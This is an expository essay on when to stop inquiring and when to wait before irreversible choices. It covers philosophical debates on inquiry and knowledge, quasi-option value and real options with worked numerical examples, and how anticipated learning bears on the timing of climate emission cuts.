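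Friedman's argument would give people a reason to stop inquiring that doesn't depend on the time, money or effort involved. But it assumes that inquirers suspend judgment. Woodard denies this, arguing that people can believe something while remaining open to finding out that they are wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that the stove is off can look at the dial without first becoming less sure. Friedman sees nothing wrong with receiving more evidence, for instance if the building's superintendent happens to call and say the stove is off, but she objects to having the question open. If Woodard is right, a person can go and look without having the question open, so Friedman's argument gives them no reason not to look.

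### Comparing inquiry with other acts

Pettigrew needs no special rule about knowledge, because on his view a person should stop inquiring when some other available act, whether or not it is an inquiry, has higher expected utility. The traveller should skip the board on the quiet evening, when looking is worth 0.5, and check it before the interview, when looking is worth 50. If one look leaves a 1 in 2,000 chance that she misread the board, a second look before the interview is worth at most 0.5, so she should look only once.

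Pettigrew explains ordinary double-checking in the same way. If a door stays shut when you pull the handle, it will almost certainly stay shut when you pull again, so a second try can barely raise your confidence that you locked it. Trying again makes sense only if leaving the door unlocked would be very bad and checking takes very little time or effort. In the hot sauce case, he thinks the person's confidence may have fallen. Seeing the bottle go into the bag might justify 99% confidence, while a three-day-old memory of seeing it might justify only 90%, so checking the bag may be worthwhile on Thursday even though it wasn't on Monday.

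People can also have good reason to leave an inquiry unfinished. A detective starts watching 24 hours of CCTV footage because she thinks DNA testing is expensive, then learns it is cheap. She should switch to the DNA test, even though she hasn't found the answer and the rest of the footage is as informative as she expected.

On this view, there is no general duty to double-check. Palmira, by contrast, argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that people ought to double-check whenever they get higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable their own thinking is. Suppose the traveller realizes that she has been mishearing people all day, and her probability that the train stops falls to 0.85. Checking the board is now worth 1.5 on the quiet evening, so she should walk over to it. But if the walk lost her 2, she would do better to get on the train, even though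 the new evidence has made checking more valuable.

### Practical and epistemic reasons to stop

As with the thoroughly tested coin, someone can still have reasons of accuracy to inquire when they no longer have practical ones. On the quiet evening, looking at the board would reduce the traveller's expected squared error about the train from 0.0475 to zero, but it isn't worth the walk. Pettigrew points out that there is always some possible evidence that someone who isn't certain should expect to improve their beliefs, though they may be unable to get it. He takes this to support Archer and Willard-Kyle, who argue that people can nearly always improve on what they know.

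A person who cares only about accuracy therefore has no reason to stop short of certainty, unless inquiry has a downside or other questions compete for their time. Suppose the traveller also thinks her connection is equally likely to leave from platform 2 or platform 3. Finding out would reduce her expected squared error on that question by 0.25, more than five times the reduction she would get from checking whether the train stops. If she has time to look up only one of these and cares only about accuracy, she should look up the platform. People who value knowledge rather than accuracy face the same kind of comparison. A detective who knows that the suspect was at the scene can make that knowledge more secure or investigate the motive, and she needs some measure of how much each would improve her position.

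Even drawing a conclusion can take attention away from another question. In Pettigrew's version of an example from Friedman, a glazier who is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building overhears which way Madison Avenue runs. She knows Park Avenue is parallel to it, so she could work out which way Park Avenue runs, but she would lose count. Friedman thinks such cases show that traditional norms of belief conflict with norms of inquiry, and *Inquiry and the epistemic* explains that she takes the two sets of norms to be jointly inconsistent. Pettigrew thinks the glazier should keep counting, because the direction of Park Avenue doesn't matter to her. But if she overheard someone describing the symptoms of a stroke, she should stop counting and think about what the symptoms meant.

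David Thorstad thinks that costs and limited abilities should count when we judge whether someone is epistemically rational, not just practically rational, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book *Inquiry Under Bounds* explains. He also wants to judge how people inquire rather than the beliefs they end up with, and he thinks simple rules of thumb can be rational in the right environment. "Trust the first passenger you ask" might be a good rule at a station full of commuters but not at one full of tourists. On Thorstad's view, the traveller who skips the board to save effort may be doing nothing epistemically wrong. His view changes how we should assess her, but it gives her no reason to check the board when doing so isn't worth the walk.

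### Knowledge that depends on the inquiry

Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, agrees with Friedman that to believe something is to treat it as settled, but he thinks the main role of belief is to start new inquiries. On his view, someone knows a thing only if they can properly take it for granted in their current inquiries, without being open to the criticism that it might be false. In his example, a host planning a meal for friends may have good evidence that a guest isn't allergic to peanuts, but may not be able to take this for granted because a mistake could kill the guest.

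On this view, when the traveller is going home she knows that the train stops at her station, but when she is going to the interview she does not, even though her evidence is the same both times. If she stops gathering evidence once she knows, she will therefore check before the interview but not before going home.

Weatherson thinks the odds matter, not the size of the stakes. On the quiet evening, skipping the board saves the traveller 1 unit if the train stops and costs her 9 more than checking if it doesn't. These odds of 9 to 1 are acceptable because she thinks the train is 19 times as likely to stop as not. Before the interview the odds are 999 to 1, so she can't take it for granted that the train stops. But suppose the board is broken and finding out would cost her 100. Not finding out now saves her 100 or loses her 900, so the odds are 9 to 1 again, and she may count as knowing even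 though the interview is just as important. So a person may stop knowing something because it has become easier to check.

Weatherson also allows people to check what they know. He discusses a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning, knows which kidney to remove, and still reads the notes before operating. Reading the notes protects against misremembering, and a rule that surgeons must always do so probably does more good than leaving it to each surgeon. Reading them a seventeenth time would add nothing worthwhile. A check also has to leave out some of what the person knows. To find out whether a good kitchen scale is still accurate, a cook should use a different scale, even a slightly worse one, because weighing the same food again on the first scale wouldn't reveal a fault.

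The theory has an awkward consequence when someone is pursuing several inquiries at once. Weatherson imagines a historian who is investigating in her spare time whether the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067. The theory implies that while that project is open, she doesn't know that the battle was in 1066, even when she is doing other work in which everyone takes the date for granted. Weatherson admits that this result is unhappy, but replies that the historian keeps all her evidence for the date and can reason from that instead.

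If this theory is right, the rule "stop when you know" adds little. The traveller can't tell whether she knows until she has considered how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and how easily she could check. On Pettigrew's view she would compare the same things, and once she has, she can decide whether to stop without asking whether she knows. Weatherson's theory is about what knowledge is, so this isn't an objection to it.

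### Whether thin evidence can close a question

Evidence can have more weight without bringing someone closer to knowledge. Suppose a man has kept a record of the traveller's train for about a thousand days, and it has skipped the station on one day in twenty, apparently at random. His probability that it will stop today is 0.95, the same as hers, but his evidence has much more weight. Yet many philosophers would deny that he knows it will stop, since he has only a statistic, like the organizer in the rodeo case. The traveller may know it because a passenger told her. Under the Knowledge Rule, she could then close the question even though her evidence has less weight, while he would have to leave it open.

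Willard-Kyle and Woodard hold that thin evidence may be enough for knowledge and still leave a good reason to look further. On Pettigrew's view, whether to look further depends on what evidence is available. Checking the departure board is worth the same to the traveller and the record-keeper, just as learning the next toss in advance was worth the same for either coin.

Weight does matter, as it did for the coins, if they can learn only about past journeys. Suppose the board is broken, and a bus that costs 60 units would certainly get either of them to an interview. This time, the traveller has taken this train 18 times and it has always stopped, while the man knows that it stopped on 949 of 998 days. With a uniform prior, each has a probability of 0.95 that it will stop today. Taking the train therefore has an expected loss of 50, so they both prefer it to the bus.

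Either of them can now find out whether the train stopped yesterday, a day neither has counted. If it didn't, the traveller's probability that it will skip the station today rises to 2/21. Her expected loss from the train is then about 95, so she switches to the bus. The man's probability rises only to 51/1001 and his expected loss is about 51, so he stays with the train. The news is worth about 1.8 units to her and nothing to him. If it costs 1 unit to get, she should find out before she chooses, and he should take the train without checking.

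## The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

An irreversible choice is one that a person cannot undo later, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense. For example, a government that floods a valley behind a dam can't restore what was there before. Someone who faces a choice like this and expects to know more soon may do better to wait, even if acting now looks clearly worthwhile.

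Governments and companies often judge a project by its net present value, which is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, with future amounts counted for less because money in hand today can earn interest. The usual rule is to go ahead if the net present value is above zero. This rule compares going ahead now with never going ahead. It leaves out the option of waiting, learning more, and going ahead only if the project still looks good. A person can therefore estimate every cost and benefit correctly, follow the rule, and still act too early.

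### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for the development of wild land, and the economist Claude Henry made a similar point in the same year. Their argument needs only two periods. Suppose a government can dam a valley now, dam it in the second period, or leave it alone. By the second period, botanists will have found out whether the valley's plants are ordinary or include the source of an important medicine. The government thinks these equally likely. The payoffs, in millions of pounds and compared with leaving the valley alone, are:

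| | First period | Second period, ordinary plants | Second period, valuable plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam now | 2 | 10 | −6 |
| Dam in the second period | 0 | 10 | −6 |
| Never dam | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damming now has an expected value of 2 + (1/2 × 10) − (1/2 × 6) = 4. Never damming is worth 0, so the usual rule favours the dam. But if the government waits and builds only if the plants are ordinary, the expected value is 1/2 × 10 = 5. It should therefore wait, even though it gives up the 2 it would have gained in the first period.

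Quasi-option value is the value of the information that the government can use because it didn't build the dam now. To calculate it, we suppose that the government preserves the valley in the first period, and compare what it can then expect with and without the botanists' findings:

QOV = the expected value of preserving now and choosing after learning − the expected value of preserving now and choosing without learning

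If the government will get the findings, preserving now has an expected value of 5. If it won't, it would build in the second period anyway, and the expected value is 2. The quasi-option value is the difference, 3, which equals the 1/2 chance of avoiding a loss times the loss of 6. A quasi-option value can never be negative, for the same reason that free evidence never lowers expected utility.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value, which assumes the valley is preserved now, differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. A government that will never see the botanists' findings should dam the valley now and expect 4. With the findings it can expect 5, so they are worth only 1 to a government still free to build, but 3 to one that has already decided to preserve the valley for the first period.

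Building the dam now is best only if its net present value exceeds the sum of two option values. The first is the figure of 3 above. The second is what Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls the simple option value. It is 2 here, because a government that turns down the dam today could still build it in the second period on its present information and expect 2. The net present value of 4 is less than 3 + 2, so the government should wait. Subtracting only the 3 would leave 1 and wrongly suggest building now.

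These results apply to a choice between building the whole dam and building nothing. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions change if the government can choose how much of the valley to develop. In that case, expecting to learn more doesn't always favour the more flexible choice. For example, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails if people are very unwilling to give up consumption at one time for more at another.

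### A factory that can wait

Economists who study investment reached the same idea by comparing a project to a financial option. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that could build a factory has a similar right, called a real option, and uses it up by building. The best-known treatment is a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Siddiqui's *TIØ 1* works through their main example, a factory that makes one widget a year for ever at no running cost.

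The factory costs $1,600 to build. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and it will then stay there for ever. The interest rate is 10%. The average future price is $200, so building now is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = $600

If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it pays $1,600 and gets $300 a year from then on, with probability 1/2. In today's money, that plan is worth

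1/2 × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1) = $773

So the firm should wait, even though building now would be very profitable on average. The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The firm could use a futures contract to protect itself completely against a change in the price, and waiting would still be worth $173 more than building now.

The result depends on how much the firm would lose by reversing its decision. If it could sell the factory for the full $1,600 after the widget price fell, building now would be worth $827 and the firm would have no reason to wait. It should wait only if the resale price would be below about $1,480. For a specialised factory it probably would be, because other widget makers would also be reluctant to buy when the widget price is low. Even general-purpose machines may sell badly if buyers can't tell the good ones from the bad.

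### Why only bad news matters

By waiting, the firm gives up $200 in first-year sales but keeps its $1,600 for another year, which is worth about $145, so the delay costs it about $55. Waiting also lets it avoid a 1/2 chance of owning a factory that cost $1,600 and will earn only $1,100. That loss would be $500 next year, or $455 in today's money, so avoiding the risk is worth about $227. Subtracting the $55 gives the net gain of $173.

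Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, proves a general rule of this kind. A person should invest now if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that investing now will soon turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Possible good news doesn't affect this comparison. If the higher price were $400 instead of $300, building now would be worth $1,100 and waiting $1,273. Both values rise by $500, so the gain from waiting is still $173. But if the lower price were $140 instead of $100, building now would be worth $800 and waiting $773, so the firm should build at once.

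"Bad news" here means news that would make the firm regret building. In another of Siddiqui's examples, the widget price stays at $200, but next year the factory will cost either $2,400 or $800. Building now is still worth $600, while waiting is worth $636 because the cost may fall. A fall would benefit a firm that waited, but it counts as bad news because a firm that had already paid $1,600 would regret building.

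Bernanke wants to explain why investment collapses in some years. He imagines that oil exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Energy-saving machines will be the better purchase if the cartel survives, and energy-using machines if it breaks up. Firms may expect either kind to earn more than money in the bank, yet buy neither until they know which they need. If many firms wait at the same time, there is a slump.

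### Two meanings of option value

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is not equivalent to quasi-option value, as Mensink and Requate showed in 2005. Anthony Fisher had argued in 2000 that it was. In the factory example, the quasi-option value is $227, which is the value of learning next year's price for a firm that has decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's value is $173, which is how much more the opportunity is worth because the firm can invest later instead of having to choose between now and never. Mensink and Requate attribute the difference to the value of postponing without learning anything, which is −$55 here.

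Traeger adds that Dixit and Pindyck's value is never below zero, because nobody has to use an option to wait. When the lower widget price is $140, the quasi-option value is about $27, less than the $55 cost of delay, so the firm builds now and Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero. Someone who saw only the positive quasi-option value might wrongly conclude that the firm should wait. Traeger considers Dixit and Pindyck's value the more straightforward guide to the decision. The quasi-option calculation better shows how much a person gains by learning and how much the delay costs.

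### How far benefits should exceed costs

In the factory example all the news arrives in one year. The value of most real projects keeps changing, so there is always something more to wait for. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found a rule for this case. Let V be what a project's benefits are worth today, and let F be its fixed cost. V changes at random from year to year, with an average growth rate of α and a variance of σ². If the interest rate is r and the opportunity never expires, the investor should first find the number b, greater than 1, that satisfies

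½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = r

and then invest as soon as V/F reaches b/(b − 1).

Suppose the interest rate is 2%, V has no tendency to grow or shrink, and its variance is 0.02, so it typically moves by about 14% a year. Then b(b − 1) = 2, so b = 2 and the ratio is also 2. The investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If the cost is 100 and the project is worth 150 today, investing now gains 50. The right to wait for 200 is worth 100 × (150/200)², or about 56, even with a one in four chance that the value never reaches 200 and the investor never builds.

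The required ratio is lower when delay costs more. Raising the interest rate from 2% to 5% lowers it from 2 to 1.56. If the interest rate stays at 2% but the project's value shrinks by an average of 5% a year, the ratio is about 1.2. McDonald and Siegel also consider inventors whose product may become worthless because of a rival's. A 3% chance of this each year has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the interest rate, so it also lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.56.

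These figures are most useful where the investor has a good record of how values change, as with many commodity prices. McDonald and Siegel begin with a harder case, a plan to build a canal through Everglades National Park. They conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost recreation, by some positive amount. That follows from their model, but nobody has comparable records for the future value of a wild wetland, so the required margin could be 10% or 100%, depending on the variance someone chooses.

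### When waiting is a mistake

Waiting gains nothing if it won't lead to better information. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about ignorance that can't be resolved. If botanists will never study the valley, preserving it for the first period is worth 2 and damming it now is worth 4. Information can also come too late. Suppose the widget price stays at $200 until the change, and building now has an expected value of $600. Waiting to learn the new price is worth $639 if the change is three years away, but only $581 if it is four years away, in which case the firm should build now.

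Waiting can also cost more than the first year's income. Suppose there is a 25% chance that another firm will build a widget factory in the meantime and take the whole market. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 773, or about $580, so the firm should again build at once. Waiting would still give the firm the same information, but the firm may no longer be able to use it.

Some information is available only to people who act. Suppose a tunnel will be worth 1,000, and nobody can tell how hard the rock is until crews start digging. The first stage costs 100. Finishing the tunnel will then cost 500 if the rock is soft or 1,500 if it is hard, with equal probability. The average total cost is 1,100, so committing to build the whole tunnel has a net present value of −100 (ignoring interest). But a company that digs the first stage, and continues only if the rock is soft, can expect −100 + (1/2 × 500) =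 150. The company would learn nothing about the rock by waiting, so here uncertainty is a reason to start, as long as the company can stop after the first stage.

People can often combine the two kinds of learning by acting on a small scale. In Siddiqui's last example, a power company needs 100 megawatts of new capacity in each of the next two years. A large coal plant would cover both years and cost $579 million, including all future running costs. Building an oil plant each year would cost $611 million, but the price of oil will rise or fall sharply next year. If the company builds one small oil plant now, it can meet the first year's need and choose the second plant after it sees the new oil price. This lowers the expected cost to about $555 million.

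Finally, doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Suppose a species of frog will die out unless a zoo starts a breeding colony now, at a cost of 2. Scientists will later find out whether returning the frog to the wild would have benefits of 14 or 2, which are equally likely. Returning it would cost another 6. If the zoo had to decide whether to release the frogs without the scientists' findings, the plan's expected value would be 8 − 6 − 2 = 0. With the findings, the zoo would release the frogs only if the benefits were 14, so the expected value of starting the colony is 1/2 × (14 − 6) − 2 = 2. Here, quasi-option value counts in favour of acting. In other cases, both choices rule out some later options, as with emitting greenhouse gases or buying costly equipment to reduce them, and the person has to compare the two losses.

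### When thin evidence favours waiting

A firm can have good reason to wait even if its evidence has a lot of weight. Even if the firm based the chances of each widget price on a century of sales records, it should still wait a year to see which price it gets. McDonald and Siegel's investor also knows exactly what the project is worth today and how its value tends to change. Both wait because conditions will change or new information will arrive, however much evidence they already have.

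The weight of evidence matters when a person is uncertain about the probabilities themselves. Bernanke represents an investor's evidence as an urn with a white marble for each good result and a black one for each bad result. He proves that if two investors can choose how much to invest and have the same share of white marbles, and so the same probability of a good result, the one with more marbles in total will invest more.

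Consider a farmer who can plant an orchard with a net value of 100p − 45, where p is the probability that a season will suit apples. At p = 1/2, the orchard is worth 5. A local weather station shows each year whether the season would have been suitable, and each year of delay costs the farmer 1. If the farmer's evidence is equivalent to one white marble and one black, a bad season lowers p to 1/3, where the orchard would lose about 11.7, and a good season raises p to 2/3, where it would be worth about 21.7. The farmer would plant only after a good season, so waiting one year is worth (1/2 × 21.7) − 1, or about 9.8. This is more than the 5 from planting now, so the farmer should wait. With 500 marbles of each colour, the farmer would plant even after a bad season, so waiting is worth only 4 and the farmer should plant now.

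As with the untested coin, having little evidence doesn't by itself justify waiting. If the weather station closes and nobody else keeps records, the farmer with two marbles should plant now too. The same is true if planting is so cheap that the orchard's net value is 100p − 10, because even learning p exactly would then be worth only 0.5, less than the cost of a year's delay.

Someone with little evidence about a project may also have little evidence about how soon more will arrive. The government deciding whether to dam the valley expects 5 from waiting if the botanists finish in time and 2 if they don't, while damming now is worth 4. It should wait only if the probability that they finish in time is above 2/3. It would have to estimate that probability from how the botanists' work is progressing and how long similar surveys have taken, because the weight of its present evidence about the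 plants doesn't provide it.

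## Expected learning and the timing of emissions cuts

A government deciding how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions makes an irreversible choice either way. Some of the carbon dioxide its country emits will stay in the air for centuries, and nobody can yet remove it cheaply. Money spent on cleaner power stations is also hard to recover. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, warns that such investments may become "stranded" if they are based on assumptions about climate science and future policy that turn out to be wrong.

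A government that expects to learn how much harm warming will do has two conflicting reasons for caution. Warming may turn out to be severe, which is a reason to emit less now, or mild, which is a reason to spend less now on cutting emissions. Economists have tried to work out which reason is stronger by comparing the best policy today if the government plans for future learning with the best policy today if nobody will ever know more.

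### A plant and a coal seam

Suppose a plant that captures carbon dioxide costs 40 to build. It will prevent damage of 100 if warming is severe and none if warming is mild, and the two are equally likely. Building it now is worth (1/2 × 100) − 40 = 10.

The government could instead wait for scientists to find out which it is, and build only if warming is severe. The delay would then make some damage unavoidable. If we call that damage d, waiting is worth

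1/2 × (100 − d − 40) = 30 − d/2

Waiting gives the government a 1/2 chance of saving the 40 it would have wasted and a 1/2 chance of suffering d, so it is better than building now as long as d is below 40. If the probability of severe warming were 0.8, waiting would be better only if d were below 10.

If the government expected no new findings, it would build the plant now, because a plant built later costs the same and prevents less damage. So when d is 20, expecting to learn more is a reason to cut emissions later.

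Expected learning can also be a reason to emit less now. Suppose a country owns a coal seam. Burning the coal would bring a benefit of 60 now but only 30 later, because other fuels will be cheaper by then. Whenever the coal is burned, the carbon will do damage of 100 if warming is severe and none if it is mild, and the two are equally likely. Burning the coal now is worth 60 − 50 = 10 on average. If the country will learn nothing, it should burn the coal now, since burning it later would lose 20 on average and never burning it is worth 0. But if the country will learn how severe warming is, it can wait and burn the coal only if warming is mild. That plan is worth 1/2 × 30 = 15 on average, so the coal should stay in the ground for now.

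### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a general condition that separates these cases. Let x be the amount of something a person chooses now, such as the number of plants. Let p stand for the probabilities they will have when they choose again, and let V(x, p) be the expected value of their best choice at that point. The condition concerns Vₓ(x, p), which is how much one more unit of x now would add to that later value:

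If Vₓ is convex in p, better information raises the best x. If Vₓ is concave in p, better information lowers it.

Better information spreads out the probabilities a person might later hold. This raises the average height of a convex curve, such as Ramsey's, and lowers that of a concave one.

For the plant, let p be the later probability of severe warming and let d be 20. If p is low, a government without a plant won't build one, so already having one adds only the damage it prevents, which is 100p. If p is high, a government without a plant will build one late. Already having one then saves the cost of 40 and the damage from delay, which is 20p. The plant's later value is the smaller of these:

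min(100p, 40 + 20p)

This curve is concave. If the government learns nothing, p stays at 1/2 and the plant is worth 50, which is more than it costs. If the government learns the truth, p becomes 0 or 1 and the plant is worth 0 or 60. The average is 30, which is less than it costs.

The value of not having burned the coal is max(100p, 30), because the country can either leave it in the ground for good and avoid the damage or get the later benefit of 30. This value is convex in p. At p = 1/2 it is 50, less than the 60 from burning the coal now. If p will turn out to be 0 or 1 with equal chance, the average value is 65, which is more than 60.

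Epstein's examples include a planner who can pave farmland but can't restore it, and a firm that can order machinery early at a lower price. Better information should lead the planner to pave less now and the firm to order less now. If Vₓ is neither convex nor concave, the theorem doesn't establish a general result, and the effect of better information depends on the probabilities and the possible findings.

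### Both irreversibilities at once

Climate policy combines the plant and the coal seam. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between emitting too much and investing too much in pollution control that turns out to be wasted. If e is the amount emitted and a is the amount of emissions prevented, we can write the two irreversibilities as limits on what the government can do in the second period:

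e₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ a₁

Under the first limit, the government can stop emitting but can't take carbon back out of the air. Under the second, it can't reduce its pollution control below the level it has already paid for. A limit affects what the government should do today only if the government might later want to break it. For example, if even the worst news would lead it to cut emissions by only half, the first limit has no effect.

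Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. A small model shows how this can happen. Let uncontrolled emissions be 1 in each of two periods. Allowing only e in a period costs ½(1 − e)², so each further cut costs more than the last. Total emissions do damage of ½s(e₁ + e₂)², where s is the severity of warming. The government wants the lowest expected total cost. The table gives the best level of emissions in the first period, as a share of uncontrolled emissions:

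| Possible values of s | No learning | Learning, carbon removable later | Learning, carbon not removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 33% | 83% | 50% |
| 2 (99%) or 102 (1%) | 14% | 20% | 13% |

If the government can remove carbon later, learning leads it to emit more today in both rows, because it can remove the extra carbon if it learns that the damage will be severe. If it can't remove carbon, it has to be more careful. Learning still leads it to emit more in the first row, but slightly less in the second, because there is a small chance of extreme damage. Irreversible emissions therefore favour caution, as Arrow and Fisher's work suggests, but this effect may be smaller than the advantage of adjusting later.

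Ulph and Ulph found their own condition under which anticipated learning calls for larger cuts today. In a working-paper version, they also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model of warming. For most values they tried, anticipated learning meant smaller cuts today, whereas many economists had taken Arrow and Fisher's argument to show the opposite.

### Precaution and attitudes to risk

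The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a version of the precautionary principle, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, interpret the principle as the claim that the prospect of better information should lead a society to do more to prevent harm today. They ask what preferences people would need to have for this claim to be true.

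In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic, and the harm depends on how much they have consumed in total. Scientists learn more about the toxicity before people decide how much to consume in the second period. Let v be the utility function for the second period, and define

A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

A measures aversion to risk. P measures prudence, which is how strongly a person wants to save more when the future becomes riskier. If the risk is small, or if the harm can take only two values, and people can freely adjust their later exposure, better information always reduces today's consumption if and only if

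P ≥ 2A

Two effects explain this condition. People who will know more can expect to choose better later, so they can consume more now. But their later consumption will also depend on what they learn, which makes it less predictable, so prudent people consume less now. The second effect outweighs the first when prudence is at least twice risk aversion. If consumption is also irreversible, the condition still guarantees that better information doesn't raise today's consumption.

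With the utility functions economists use most, the condition requires relative risk aversion of at most 1. Someone whose relative risk aversion is exactly 1 is indifferent between keeping their present income and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. Many people would refuse that gamble, which suggests that their risk aversion is above 1 and that anticipated learning should lead them to cut emissions less today. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence hardly settles whether risk aversion is above 1.

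Their numerical example shows how much relative risk aversion matters. Each unit consumed does damage of 0.8 or 1.15, with equal probability, and 90% of what people consume in the first period is still toxic in the second. Suppose research will move the probability of the higher damage to either 30% or 70%. If relative risk aversion is 1/2 and people can't remove the toxic stock, the prospect of this research lowers today's consumption from 10 units to less than 2. If relative risk aversion is 2 and people can remove the stock, it raises today's consumption from about 2.9 units to about 4.0. If relative risk aversion is exactly 1, it has no effect on today's consumption unless people can't remove the stock.

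Epstein found the same cutoff in a problem about saving. Better information about future returns leads a person to save more if their relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1. With these utility functions, a person with high risk aversion is also unwilling to give up consumption at one time for more at another. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for caution fails under this condition.

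This is a demanding interpretation of the precautionary principle, and a government can follow the Rio Declaration without meeting the condition. The capture plant was worth 10 on average even though nobody knew whether warming would be severe, so uncertainty alone was no reason to reject it. The condition P ≥ 2A determines whether anticipated learning makes today's cuts larger or smaller, but not whether they should be large. In the numerical example, a society with relative risk aversion of 2 consumes 4.0 units when it expects to learn, still much less than the 10 units a less risk-averse society would consume if it expected to learn nothing.

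### What the numerical models find

Researchers have also studied the timing of cuts with integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. In the best-known early ones, by William Nordhaus and by Alan Manne and Richard Richels, anticipated learning had little or no effect on today's policy. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the choice of utility function may explain this. Many of these models set relative risk aversion at 1, the value at which the effect of learning disappears if nothing is irreversible.

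Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, gives another explanation. Let x₁ and x₂ be emissions in the two periods and let C₂ be the total cost in the second period, including damage. Then learning has no effect on the best x₁ if

∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

This means that today's emissions don't change the cost of emitting a little more or less tomorrow. Suppose each tonne of carbon does an expected 50 of damage, however many other tonnes people emit, and cutting today doesn't change the cost of cutting later. The government should prevent every tonne that costs less than 50 to prevent. It may later learn that the damage is 10 or 90 and change its policy, but that gives it no reason to choose differently today. Learning can affect today's choice only if the two periods interact, for instance because each extra tonne does more harm when there is already more carbon in the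 air.

Webster tested this with a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which industrialized countries choose one limit on their emissions growth for 2010 to 2019 and another for 2020 to 2100. Three things are uncertain: how much the climate warms in response to carbon dioxide, how fast the ocean absorbs heat and carbon, and how costly a given amount of warming is. Each has a low-damage value with probability 0.8 and a high-damage value with probability 0.2. In one version the countries learn all three values before 2020, and in the other they learn nothing.

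Learning makes a large difference after 2020. There is an 80% chance that the countries will find damage to be lower than expected and emit more than they would have without learning, and a 14% chance that they will emit less. But in both versions, the best policy for the first decade is to set no limit. Webster also tried a first period of forty years and discount rates from 0% to 10%, and the best first-period policy was still almost always the same in both versions. To make it differ, he had to assume, for example, an 85% chance of high climate sensitivity, an 85% chance of slow ocean uptake and at least a 95% chance of costly damage. Under those assumptions, the best limits for the first decade were tighter with learning than without it.

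This result is weak support for a policy of waiting. The best policy in the model has no early limits even when nobody will learn anything, so this follows from the assumed costs and damages. Webster also thinks the model contains almost no interaction between periods, and that most climate models leave out interactions that could be important. When he added an interaction in which policy affects technical progress, learning could matter more.

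Models also disagree because they define sunk investment differently. Kolstad treats pollution control equipment as sunk if it wears out slowly. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, treat it as sunk if it can't be turned to another use. A turbine that lasts forty years but is easy to resell is therefore sunk under Kolstad's definition but not under theirs. In their model, a society should invest more in the long run if the pollutant lasts longer, but how hard the equipment is to convert makes no difference. They note that these results don't hold under the other definitions in the literature. Their model also leaves out learning and describes a distant steady state, so it is little help in deciding what to do this decade.

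### Insurance and doubtful probabilities

Emissions cuts work like insurance, because they prevent the most damage in the cases where people are worst off. Most of the models above value cuts by their average benefit, and *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (2024) criticizes conventional models for leaving out this insurance value. In the plant example, suppose that preventing a unit of damage matters 1.5 times as much as saving a unit of money, because severe warming would make people poorer. Waiting still gives a 1/2 chance of saving 40, but the possible loss is now 1.5 × d, so waiting is better only if d is below about 27, down from 40.

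The probabilities may rest on little evidence. Webster took his from surveys of experts, who disagreed widely. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, use a broad notion of uncertainty to look for policies that remain sensible when such inputs are doubtful. They also study when greater concern about uncertainty should lead governments to act sooner.

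The cautious rule Γ-maximin, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility, shows how this could happen. Suppose the government thinks the probability of severe warming is between 0.3 and 0.7. Building now costs 40 either way. Waiting costs 40 + d if warming is severe and nothing if it is mild, so its highest expected cost is 0.7 × (40 + d). Waiting is better only if d is below about 17. If the government used the midpoint, 0.5, the limit would again be 40.

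Here, low evidential weight is a reason to act sooner. But this conclusion comes from Γ-maximin, which can also lead people to refuse free evidence, as it did with the two coins. If the government cared only about wasting money on a plant it didn't need, the worst-case probability of severe warming would be 0.3, and the rule would favour waiting instead.

### How strong the case for waiting is

The best argument for delay starts from the fact that a government has to choose only its next step. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008) make this point in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, though they also stress that unlikely but very harmful outcomes are the main concern. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so one decade's emissions add only a little to the total, and a government that cuts late can make up some of the difference by cutting faster. Later generations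 may also have cheaper technology. Suppose d is only 10 and the plant's price will fall from 40 to 30. Waiting is then worth 1/2 × (100 − 10 − 30) = 30, three times as much as building now.

Early cuts also have drawbacks that these models leave out. In a Times Higher Education report on the Ulphs' paper, Alistair Ulph said that cutting emissions immediately would mean much higher fuel prices, which could be politically dangerous.

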